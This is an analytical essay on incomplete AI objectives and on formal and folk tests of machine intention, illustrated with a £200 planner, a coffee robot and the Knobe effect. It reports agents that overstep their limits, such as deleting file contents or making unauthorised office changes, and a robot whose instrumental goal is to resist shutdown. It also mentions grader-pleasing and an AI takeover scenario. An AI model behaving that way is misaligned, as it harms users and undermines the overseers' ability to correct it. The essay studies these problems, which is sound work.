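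The planner now has two plans to choose from. One is a harmless business venture that is equally likely to earn £200 or nothing. The other is to arrange Herbert's fatal accident, which brings in £200 for certain.

- Harmless plan: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100
- Deadly plan: 1 × 200 = 200

The planner picks the deadly plan. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty, P, for causing a death. The deadly plan then scores 200 − P, so the planner rejects it only if P is more than 100.

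The penalty, P, must be larger when more money is at stake. If the prize is V and the harmless plan succeeds with probability s, P has to exceed V × (1 − s). If a designer sets P at 1,000 with household sums in mind, the planner will be safe until someone asks it for £2 million, when the same odds would require a penalty of more than a million. A penalty of this kind doesn't forbid killing, because a large enough prize outweighs it. To forbid killing, the designer would have to remove the deadly plans before the planner compares scores. This would require a cut-off for how likely a death must be before a plan is removed, because almost every plan carries some tiny chance of killing someone.

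The penalty also works only if the planner's predictions and records include the death. If a death has a one in ten chance of being registered, the average penalty is a tenth of P, so P must exceed 1,000. If deaths are never registered, no penalty is large enough. When measurement is imperfect, a plan that hides the body can even score better than one that leaves it in view. And a penalty for death does not lower the score of a plan in which Herbert loses both hands and the firm pays the same £200.

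Greater ability does not help by itself, because a more capable planner finds more plans, including more harmful ones, and its score does not penalise the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world of limited resources in which the objective includes only some of the things people value. They derive the conditions under which endless optimisation makes people's overall situation arbitrarily bad, and find that letting people update the objective during optimisation can help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for any sufficiently capable agent, unless its objective contains an astronomical amount of information. The same imperfect objective can be useful if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited. Wiener suspected as much in 1964, writing that an inadequate view of human purposes had done relatively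 little harm because people lacked the technical power to act on it.

Language models are not such simple planners. Any of them could explain why killing Herbert for £200 is wrong, yet they still do damage that nobody thought to rule out. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave four advanced models 150 programming tasks, each with a hidden test for a particular harm. On average, the models completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing that harm. In one task, the user wanted a script that would add the contents of one file to another, without adding them again if it ran twice. The agent's script emptied the first file after copying it, which prevented duplication but destroyed the contents of a file the user hadn't asked to change.

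Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker models had already caused harm, so the 37% does not estimate how often agents behave well in ordinary work. Human reviewers also rejected 4 of 25 sampled tasks as unrealistic or badly tested. But the result shows that a model can pass every check on the goal while doing something its user would have forbidden if asked.

### Penalties for side effects

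Amodei and colleagues discuss a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but cannot list everything else the robot might break. They therefore considered penalising change in general, so that the robot would do its job in ways that leave everything else alone.

It is hard to decide what counts as change. If the robot must keep the room as it was at the start, it will also try to stop people from moving things. It makes more sense to compare what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, and later methods often use a baseline of this kind, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. But doing nothing is not always safe, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Using this baseline also involves a moral assumption. A robot that watches Herbert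 fall into the machinery and does nothing has changed nothing, so it receives no penalty, although many people would blame a human bystander who did the same.

A well-known later method, attainable utility preservation, measures change by its effect on what the agent could still achieve. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which may have nothing to do with its task. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each extra goal after acting, and how well it could pursue it after doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the penalty as the sum of the differences:

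Penalty(action) = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on extra goal i. The agent subtracts this penalty, scaled and multiplied by a chosen weight, from its ordinary reward. If one extra goal is to deliver water in the vase, breaking the vase makes the agent less able to do that, so the penalty rises. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents in simple test environments avoided side effects even when the extra goals were random.

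This probably would not have saved Herbert. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the method protects the agent's own options. If none of the extra goals depends on Herbert, killing him leaves those options unchanged, so the method does not penalise it. The paper proposes instead to put a constraint against harming people first, and let the agent pursue its own objective only among the plans that satisfy the constraint. This is like removing the deadly plan from the list, but it requires the agent to recognise harm to people.

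A general penalty on changes also doesn't distinguish the changes worth making from the rest. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes that it is acceptable to break a vase to save a life, but not to knock over an inhabited building. To get both cases right, an agent must know roughly what everything around it is worth, which is the information the designer hoped to avoid supplying. The penalty must also be weighted heavily enough to prevent the harm, but not so heavily that the agent does nothing. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight automatically, raising it after each bad outcome until such outcomes fall to a rate the user has chosen. That is reasonable for software bugs but less so for deaths, because some have to occur before the system becomes more careful.

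If Mr White had bought a planner of this sort, he would have had no say in its baseline or weight, and probably would not have known they existed. The person who chose them would be more at fault for the accident than Mr White, especially after decades of warnings about incomplete objectives.

### Written limits on means

Because language models can follow written instructions, their developers can also tell them what not to do. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These rules restrict Claude's own actions rather than giving it goals to promote, so Claude must not help with such an attack but is not required by them to do whatever would prevent one. It can always obey all the rules at once by refusing.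 Under the late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models working as agents were to stay within the scope agreed with the user and minimize side effects. Both companies revise these documents from time to time.

An absolute rule of this kind is closer to Anscombe's view than to a penalty, which a large enough prize can outweigh. In the version of Transplant where the surgeon can prevent five murders by committing one, an agent with an absolute rule against murder would let the five die. Anthropic's list mainly concerns catastrophes, however, so the constitution would leave a single death like Herbert's to Claude's general judgment.

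A written limit is useful only if the model obeys it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. All the models had instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous. In one task, the user wanted to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice had sent two emails with that subject. Some models forwarded one of them without asking which one the user meant. Across the 45 ambiguous tasks, the models made some change without asking in 38.8% of runs.

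The models did better on the remaining 156 tasks, where the request was clear. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 4.1% also included a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the request was only to answer a customer. The study's headline figure of 12.8% is higher because it includes the ambiguous tasks, on which the study automatically counts the goal as achieved. The study did not measure harm, and an unauthorised comment may do none. But the results show that models can understand a task well enough to finish it and still go beyond what they were allowed to do.

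Three of the models made 52–71% fewer unauthorised changes when stricter instructions required them to confirm changes first, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A company selling an assistant has a commercial reason to prefer the version that completes more tasks, even though it makes more unauthorised changes.

Written limits also affect who is at fault. Suppose the paw had come with a printed promise that it would never kill anyone to grant a wish. Mr White would then have had good reason to think his wish was safe, and the maker could not have claimed that the danger was unforeseeable, because the promise described it. If Mr White had instead read that the paw might do anything he did not forbid, more of the fault would be his. Most users of AI agents are somewhere in between. They know that agents make mistakes, but they cannot be expected to list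 every file an agent should leave alone.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, thinks it is a mistake to give machines fixed objectives. He calls the difficulty of stating an objective precisely enough the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat because his food did too. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, quote his alternative, a machine that pursues people's objectives but "is necessarily uncertain as to what they are". Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting, and to let people switch it off, since their wanting to switch it off suggests that it has misunderstood them.

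The £200 example shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose the planner knows so little about families that it sees only one chance in 200 that Mr White would mind losing his son. If he would mind, it puts the loss at £10,000. On average, the deadly plan is now worth 200 − (10,000 ÷ 200) = 150, which still beats the harmless plan's 100. But suppose it can also ask Mr White, at a cost of £1 in lost time. If he says he would mind, it will follow the harmless plan, and otherwise the deadly one. Asking is therefore worth

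(0.995 × 200) + (0.005 × 100) − 1 = 198.5

So the planner asks, Mr White is horrified, and Herbert lives. A planner that merely acted on its best estimate would have killed him.

This works only if the planner has considered that Herbert might matter. If it had ruled that out, asking would look like a waste of £1. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested, as a partial safeguard, that an uncertain agent assume a random change to the world is more likely to be bad than good, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. The planner must also mention Herbert's death when it asks, because Mr White would happily have agreed to "compensation from your son's employer".

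More disturbingly, the calculation leads the planner to kill Herbert if his father says he doesn't mind. Wright and Sparks object to Russell's proposal for this reason. People sometimes want bad things, as Russell recognises, and a machine that finds out exactly what they want will help them get it, in which case most of the fault lies with the wisher.

A designer could have the machine take everyone's preferences into account, including Herbert's. That would protect him from a father who wanted the money, but perhaps not from five patients who needed his organs. If the machine adds up preferences and maximises the total, it faces the same problem as the consequentialist surgeon.

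People can also want something innocent and accept terrible consequences for others. Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a man who buys an AI system to save his struggling business. He suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway. The systems eventually do take over, and they use all the resources in the universe to keep businesses like his thriving. Grace argues that it makes little sense to ask whether the man's values or the AI's produced this outcome, because it needed both. The makers and legislators who left the decision to him contributed too. Her argument is about causes, so it does not follow that everyone involved is equally to blame. The buyer knew the risk, but his own purchase made almost no difference to it, whereas a legislator might have prevented the takeover.

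Wright and Sparks would like machines to reason about which ends are good, not only about what people want. Their machine would refuse to kill Herbert even if his whole family asked it to. They think it should still be uncertain, but about what there is good reason to do rather than about what people want. But a machine with its own view of good ends may act on that view when it is wrong. People would then have to argue with it, whereas they could correct Russell's machine just by telling it what they wanted.

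## The coffee robot and formal tests of what a machine intends

The planner that arranges Herbert's death for £200 feels nothing about it, yet it seems natural to say that it killed him on purpose. We usually work out what people intended by asking them or by imagining what we would have wanted in their place, but neither method is much use with a machine. Some computer scientists therefore define intention by what an agent would have done if things had been different, which doesn't require knowing whether the agent is conscious. Lawyers may not need more than that. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent was never simply a report on inner mental states.

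Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It must get beans, operate the espresso machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. Suppose its owner has run out of beans, but a neighbour has left a bag in their shared kitchen. The robot could go to the shop or give up, but it takes the neighbour's beans, which creates a 90% chance that the neighbour will miss breakfast.

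### Causal models

The definitions all start from a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for each. A variable is something that could turn out in more than one way, such as whether the robot has beans, and its rule describes how it depends on the other variables. Here, the robot has beans if it takes the neighbour's or buys some, the owner gets coffee if the robot has beans, and the neighbour usually misses breakfast if the robot takes the neighbour's beans. Chance events, such as whether the neighbour has any bread, are variables that nothing else in the model affects.

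Because the rules are written separately, we can override one and keep the rest. To find out what would happen if the robot had beans without doing anything to get them, we set the variable for having beans to "yes", ignore its usual rule, and follow the others. The owner then gets coffee and the neighbour eats breakfast. Researchers call this an intervention, and the tests of intention below all depend on it or something like it.

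### A formula for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use such models to give an agent a degree of blameworthiness, from 0 to 1, for a particular bad outcome. They compare the agent's action, a, with an alternative, a′:

Blame relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The symbols have these meanings:

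- δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was under a than it would have been under a′. If a made the outcome less likely, δ is 0.
- c(a) and c(a′) are the expected costs of the two actions, such as effort, danger or distress.
- max(c(a′) − c(a), 0) is the extra cost of the alternative, or 0 if the alternative would have cost no more.
- N is a number greater than the cost of any available action. It determines how much of an excuse cost provides, and the larger it is, the weaker the excuse.

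The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative.

Costs matter because people don't usually blame a man for failing to save a stranger if he would have had to give up his own life. His choice fully determined whether the stranger died, so δ is 1. But if the cost of his own death is close to N, the fraction is close to 0, and so is his blame.

In the robot's case, the bad outcome is the lost breakfast. Taking the beans makes it 90% likely, and neither alternative would have caused it, so δ is 0.9 for both alternatives. Suppose that N is 10, that going to the shop costs 2 more than taking the beans, and that giving up costs nothing extra.

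- Relative to going to the shop: 0.9 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.72
- Relative to giving up: 0.9 × (10 − 0) / 10 = 0.9

The robot's overall blame is therefore 0.9. Getting the owner coffee does not reduce it, because the formula has no term for the good an action does. If the robot had needed the beans to save five lives, its blame would still be 0.9.

A designer could avoid this by counting the lost coffee as a cost of giving up, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of costs partly to whoever builds the model. If this added 6 to the cost of giving up, blame relative to giving up would fall to 0.36. Overall blame would then be 0.72, because the robot could still have gone to the shop. But this would count the good end as if it were a burden on the robot.

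In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. The formula puts his blame for the one death at 1 if he pulls the lever. If he doesn't, his blame for the five deaths is also 1, assuming that pulling it would be no burden to him. The formula gives a separate figure for each outcome and doesn't weigh them against each other, so he can't use it to decide what to do.

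Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible". Some people would say that a person who diverts the trolley is responsible for one death but should not be blamed for it. On that reading, 0.9 measures how much the robot raised the chance of the lost breakfast when it could have avoided doing so, and doesn't imply that the robot deserves any blame.

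The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor who never read the warnings may think a drug is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that these people should have had. It is harder to say what a robot should have known. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Hal Ashton, a researcher at University College London, observes that people are good at judging what other people ought to know but probably not what an algorithm ought to know, partly because AI systems lacked common sense. That is less true of a robot that runs on a modern language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about everyday life. But a robot might still learn beliefs that happen to suit its objective, such as that neighbours rarely mind what it does.

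More strangely, the robot's blame also falls if someone else would have done the harm anyway. Suppose a second robot in the building would have taken the beans with probability 0.8 if the first had left them. The neighbour would then have had a 72% chance of missing breakfast anyway, so δ and the first robot's blame both fall to 0.18. If the second robot had been certain to take the beans, the first would have no blame.

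Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this consequence. In their example, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons a man whom he would otherwise have been persuaded to shoot. If the persuasion was certain to succeed, Jones's blame for the death is 0, even though he intended and caused it. They reply that such certainty is rare. But a company may run thousands of copies of the same agent, and it would be odd if each copy had an excuse because another would have done the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner see a similar problem with fishermen who each justifiably expect the rest to overfish. Each fisherman's blame for the collapse of the fish stock is low, while the blame of the whole group, treated as one agent, is close to 1. They leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

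### What the robot meant to do

Intention needs a separate definition, because the blame formula makes no mention of it. Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would have made that other action just as good for the agent. In symbols, the agent did a and intended the outcome o if

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

where U is the value that the agent expects to get.

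Suppose the robot gains 10 from having coffee, loses 1 by taking the neighbour's beans, and loses 3 by going to the shop. The table shows the value of each action as things are and after two interventions.

| Action | As things are | Robot has beans anyway | Neighbour misses breakfast anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the neighbour's beans | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Go to the shop | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fetch nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |

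If the robot were going to have beans anyway, it would do better to fetch nothing, because 10 is more than 9, so it intended to get the beans. If the neighbour were going to miss breakfast anyway, taking the beans would still be the robot's best choice, so the robot did not intend the lost breakfast, even though it could predict it.

The same reasoning applies to the rest of the robot's plan. It intends to operate the espresso machine, and if someone tries to switch it off, it intends to stay on. AI researchers call these instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. The robot doesn't have to fear death to resist being switched off, and it would have no reason to resist if it were guaranteed to stay on until the coffee was ready.

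Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path in the causal model from the agent's decision to something the agent values. The beans are on such a path because they lead to coffee, but the lost breakfast is not, because it leads to nothing in the robot's objective. An awkward consequence is that an agent whose objective leaves out people's welfare cannot intend harm to them as an end, however much harm it does. It can intend harm only as a means, as the planner did when it killed Herbert. His death led to the £200, and the planner would have had no reason to arrange it if he had been going to die in the machinery anyway.

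### Which alternatives and which reasons

The conclusion that the robot intended to get the beans depends on comparing its action with fetching nothing. If the only alternative were buying beans at the shop, the robot would have beans either way, so guaranteeing them would change nothing, and the test would imply that it did not intend to get them. The robot gained only a shorter trip by taking the neighbour's beans instead of buying some.

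Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose earlier definition has the same structure, call the alternatives in the comparison the reference set. They show that choosing this set can be a moral decision. In one of their examples, a man can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He saves George. If his choice is compared only with doing nothing, he counts as intending only to save George. If the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, he counts as intending to spare his shoes as well, so an investigator who leaves out that better alternative will miss the discreditable motive.

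An agent can also have more than one reason to act. Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. Both papers solve this by finding the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if all of them were guaranteed. That set contains both deaths. It has to be the smallest because otherwise it could include any side effect, such as the damage to the table.

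Ward and colleagues depart from the 2018 definition, which required an intended outcome to be the best of those the agent thought possible. They imagine an algorithm that shows people addictive videos to keep them watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best result for the algorithm, but the algorithm cannot influence whether it happens. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues count only outcomes that the agent's decision causes according to the agent's own model of the world, so under their definition the algorithm intends to keep people watching while they are awake.

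A different tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, defines intention by what an agent does after deciding. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises a well-known version, in which intention is "choice with commitment". An agent that intends something looks for ways to bring it about and checks whether its attempts are working, but it need not intend every side effect it expects. This definition gives the same result for the robot, which would look for beans elsewhere if the bag turned out to be empty but would do nothing if the neighbour turned out to have some bread. Bennett's two bombers would differ in the same way if a civilian survived.

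### The loop

In Thomson's loop case, the side track rejoins the main track in front of the five people, and only the body of the person on the side track stops the trolley from reaching them. Someone who pulls the lever seems to be using that person to save the five. Thomson thought pulling the lever was permissible, but people usually judge it less acceptable than pulling the lever when there is no loop.

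Without the loop, the test is easy to apply. The agent would have pulled the lever even if nobody had been on the side track, so he did not intend the death. With the loop, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the answer depends on how we write the model.

One model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the person, the person dying, and the trolley stopping. The collision causes both the death and the stop, so in this model the agent intended the collision but not the death. A simpler model has no variable for the collision, and the death itself stops the trolley. In that model, the agent intended the death.

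Ward and colleagues do not discuss the loop, but their test gives the same pair of answers. In the model with three variables, suppose the trolley would hit the person even if the agent left the lever alone. The trolley would stop and the five would live, so leaving the lever alone would be just as good as pulling it. The agent therefore intended the collision. If instead the person would die anyway, perhaps of a heart attack, but without stopping the trolley, the agent would still have to pull the lever to save the five, so he did not intend the death. If the model has no separate variable for the collision, guaranteeing the death also guarantees that the trolley stops, so by this test he did intend the death.

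This is the closeness problem again, as a question about how many variables to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the simpler model is right for an agent who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him. That is sensible for people, but it favours an agent with a more detailed model of the world. A very capable machine could list dozens of intermediate steps between collision and death, and it would then intend only the earliest of them. The coffee robot has the same defence if its model separates "the robot has beans" from "the neighbour has no beans", because it then intended only the first.

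### Harms that an agent foresees

None of this captures oblique intent, which an agent has towards a result that it does not aim at but knows is almost certain. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. By the 2018 definition, he intends to blow up the plane and collect the money but does not intend to kill the passengers, a conclusion that would satisfy few people.

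Ashton adds a second definition. Given that an agent directly intended some result, it obliquely intended a side effect if either of these is true for a chosen threshold, C:

- the probability of the side effect, given the action, is greater than C
- the probability of the side effect, given the action and given that the agent gets what it wanted, is greater than C.

The second condition stops a bomber from escaping the charge by using an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably survive, so the first condition fails. But if the bomber gets his money, it will be because the plane exploded and they died, so he still obliquely intended their deaths.

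Applying this definition requires knowing how likely the side effect was, but not how much the agent valued it. The lost breakfast had a probability of 0.9, so the coffee robot obliquely intended it if C is 0.85 but not if C is 0.95. "Almost certain" suggests the higher figure. In that case the robot intended the lost breakfast in neither sense, although its degree of blame for it is 0.9.

Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* also lists ten requirements that an agent must meet before any such definition applies to it. The agent must have actions to choose from and a world that those actions can change. It must be able to predict the results of its actions with its own causal model, and someone must have a reliable model to compare that with. It also needs plans and at least one state of the world that it prefers to others. An ordinary coffee machine fails because it chooses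 nothing. A program in the early stages of reinforcement learning also fails, in a way, because it tries actions at random to discover their results and so can hardly intend them.

The same paper says that a good definition of intent should allow someone to intend a result that is unlikely or never happens, as long as they foresee that their action could cause it. Under such a definition, anyone who intends an end must also intend the necessary steps towards it. Ward and colleagues say that their test meets all these requirements but does not treat side effects as intended, so it needs to be paired with a test such as Ashton's.

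### Automating double effect

A program that can tell means from side effects can, in theory, apply the principle of double effect. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote a version of the principle in formal logic that a computer can check. Their first four conditions resemble Mangan's, except that they require a net benefit above a set amount instead of a serious enough reason. They added a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but left it out of the program because it was too hard to formalise.

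To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes from its description of the situation every statement about the people and things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means. The researchers tried this on two trolley cases, each with two people in danger. In the first, the agent can divert the trolley towards one person. If the program deletes that person, the two still survive, so the death is a side effect and the act passes. In the second, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. With that person deleted, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means and the act fails, although it passes every other condition.

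The loop fails for the same reason as the push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention a weaker principle, triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for such cases. It allows an agent to act even if a harm is the means to a good result, provided that the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. Triple effect would not permit the collision under Ward and colleagues' test, because that test treats every step an agent's plan needs as intended.

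Deleting things can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the program's description of the kitchen says that the beans belong to the neighbour. Deleting every statement about the neighbour then also deletes the beans, so the robot can't make coffee. The lost breakfast would count as a means, although the robot has no use for it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and note a similar difficulty when two events involve the same objects.

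They also needed to know what the agent intends. They imagined two self-driving cars with the same options and utility function, each of which must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can, so only the other complies with double effect. If a planner has an explicit goal, a checker can read the intention off the program. They thought this kind of checking was impossible when the checker can see only a system's inputs and outputs. The checker could ask such a system what it intended, but would have to trust it to answer honestly.

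### Changing the situation and watching

Ward and colleagues get round this with a test that does not require looking inside the system. They change its situation so that an outcome is guaranteed and see whether its behaviour changes. They prove that this test identifies the same intentions as their original definition if the agent always responds to a change in the best possible way and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems do not meet these conditions, so a change in their behaviour is evidence of intention rather than proof.

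Their first test used 2022 results on the program that ran past its coin in a game called CoinRun. By their test, that program had not intended to get the coin, at least not as its only reason, but the version trained with coins in many places had. They could not rule out more complicated combinations of reasons, because checking every set of outcomes that included the coin was not feasible.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, an older language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help.

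In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when he mentioned an apple. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hinted at monkeys first, then at bananas once the user had said "monkey". So it intended "monkey" as a means and "banana" as an end, and did not intend "apple".

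One result was ambiguous about whether GPT-4 intended to teach a user something. GPT-4 translated a French text when the user asked, but refused when he added that he already knew what the text taught. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him its contents, since it refused once he knew them. But the added sentence also named the subject, which GPT-4 had been trained not to help with. GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject the first time, much like a man in a well-known philosophical example who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The man did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Or GPT-4 may have recognised the subject all along, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.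 In that case, it may have taught him intentionally.

Any sentence that guarantees an outcome also affects a language model in other ways, which complicates the test. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured how easily a single sentence can influence an agent, by interrupting its written reasoning at 240 points and adding a claim that its second-choice move was correct. The less settled the agent was on a move, the more the added sentence tended to change its preference, with a correlation of −0.42. So an undecided model that changes its behaviour during a test of intention may only be suggestible. The study also tried a neutral sentence that named no move, and a careful test of intention would need a similar control.

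In their experiment with o3, Højmark and colleagues avoided part of this problem by changing the model's beliefs through further training rather than by adding a sentence to the task. But they asked only whether the model was acting to please its grader.

### Scores for intention

After an accident, investigators may have a record of what a machine did but no chance to rerun it with the outcome guaranteed. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose two measures for such cases. They calculate the highest and lowest probability of the harm that any reasonable agent could have produced in the same situation. The difference between the two is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent's choices mattered. The intention quotient is where the agent's own behaviour falls within that range:

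Intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

Here P is the probability of the harm given how the agent behaves. An agent that does everything it can to cause the harm scores 1, and one that does everything it can to avoid the harm scores 0.

They tried this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. In the accident itself, the first driving program had an intention quotient of 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18 because no way of driving would have made much difference. The researchers therefore generated similar scenarios by changing factors such as the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the program's intention quotient was 0.86 and the scope of agency was 0.52. Both were above their thresholds, which they took as evidence that the program meant to hit the pedestrian.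 A second program's intention quotient was 0.53 even after 100 scenarios, too close to the middle to support a conclusion either way. A third program's was 0.14, which was evidence that it did not mean to hit the pedestrian.

The coffee robot shows the weakness of this method. If its only options are the neighbour's beans, the shop and giving up, the probability that the neighbour loses breakfast ranges from 0 to 0.9. The robot's choice gives 0.9, so its intention quotient is 1. This looks like overwhelming evidence that it set out to ruin the neighbour's breakfast, but Ward and colleagues' test shows that it did not. A car that is only trying to arrive quickly could get a high score in the same way.

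Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method finds only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because they don't know what the agent believed. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, because a machine trying to cause a harm would seldom do as much to avoid it as a low score indicates. The method also requires an accurate model of the whole situation, which investigators often won't have. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), presents the two measures as a way to help determine responsibility when an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

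*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that infers what agents want and believe from the paths they take. To check that the inferred beliefs mattered, the researchers altered them and measured how much the program's predictions about the agents' goals changed. The effect was about 0.02 when the program had seen a quarter of a path and smaller when it had seen half, so the method is still far from being able to show a court what a machine believed.

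In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) want to measure how far a system functions like something that has intentions, so that people can supervise it accordingly. They do not try to find out whether it intended a particular harm. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, acting on its own initiative, persistence over time, and coherence. The average places it at one of five levels. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight would score about 3, the second-highest level, and suggest that a lawyer should have to approve its important clauses.

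They have not yet tried the test on real systems, and the levels are provisional. They stress that developers can lower a system's score by design, for instance by giving it less memory or fewer chances to act unprompted. But an average can hide a low score on the quality that matters most. A robot with full marks for everything except foresight, and zero for foresight, would score 3.2 and reach the same level as the contract assistant, although it could not have intended, directly or obliquely, any harm it failed to foresee.

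## The chairman, the hacking assistant and whom people blame

Unlike the formal tests of intention, most people's use of the word "intentionally" depends on whether a result is good or bad. Joshua Knobe, an American philosopher, discovered this with a very short story about a businessman. Researchers have since used similar stories about robots and AI systems to study when people blame the machine and when they blame its user.

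### The chairman

For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two versions of a story. In one, the chairman of a company learns that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. The company goes ahead, and the environment suffers. The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

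Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result when 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, and when it moved them out, 30% said he had done so intentionally.

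Neither direct nor oblique intent explains these answers. The chairman has no direct intent towards the environment in either version, because he would start the programme for the money whatever it did to the environment. He has oblique intent in both, because he knows what will happen. Someone who used "intentionally" in either sense would give the same answer to both versions.

Knobe's samples were small, but the effect also appeared in a larger sample. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman's story to 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. They found a larger gap than Knobe had, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 7.5% the help. The gap was narrower among first-generation immigrants and wider among managers.

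Philosophers still disagree about the explanation. Knobe noticed that people blamed the agents for the harm much more than they praised them for the help, with average ratings out of 6 of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. He suggested that this difference may explain why people call the harm intentional but not the help. He later refined the idea, proposing that people compare an agent's attitude with the attitude he ought to have. The chairman ought to want to help the environment and be reluctant to harm it, so his indifference is enough to make the harm intentional but not the help.

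Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed a rival explanation based on conversation rather than the concept of intention. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally seems to excuse him. People may therefore say that he harmed it intentionally to make clear that he is to blame, even if they don't think he aimed at the harm. Knobe pointed out in a reply that Adams and Steadman did not dispute his finding about how people use the word "intentionally".

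The German results give some reason to doubt the rival explanation. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues asked about blame first, so people could condemn the chairman before they answered the question about intention. The 110 people who said he had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, so they evidently did not think their answer excused him.

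If Knobe is right, people call a harm intentional partly because they already disapprove of it. They cannot then treat the intention as an independent reason to call the act wrong, which is a problem for double effect. Supporters of double effect can avoid this by using a stricter definition of intention, such as the one Ward and colleagues proposed, but then they cannot claim that it is what everyone means by the word.

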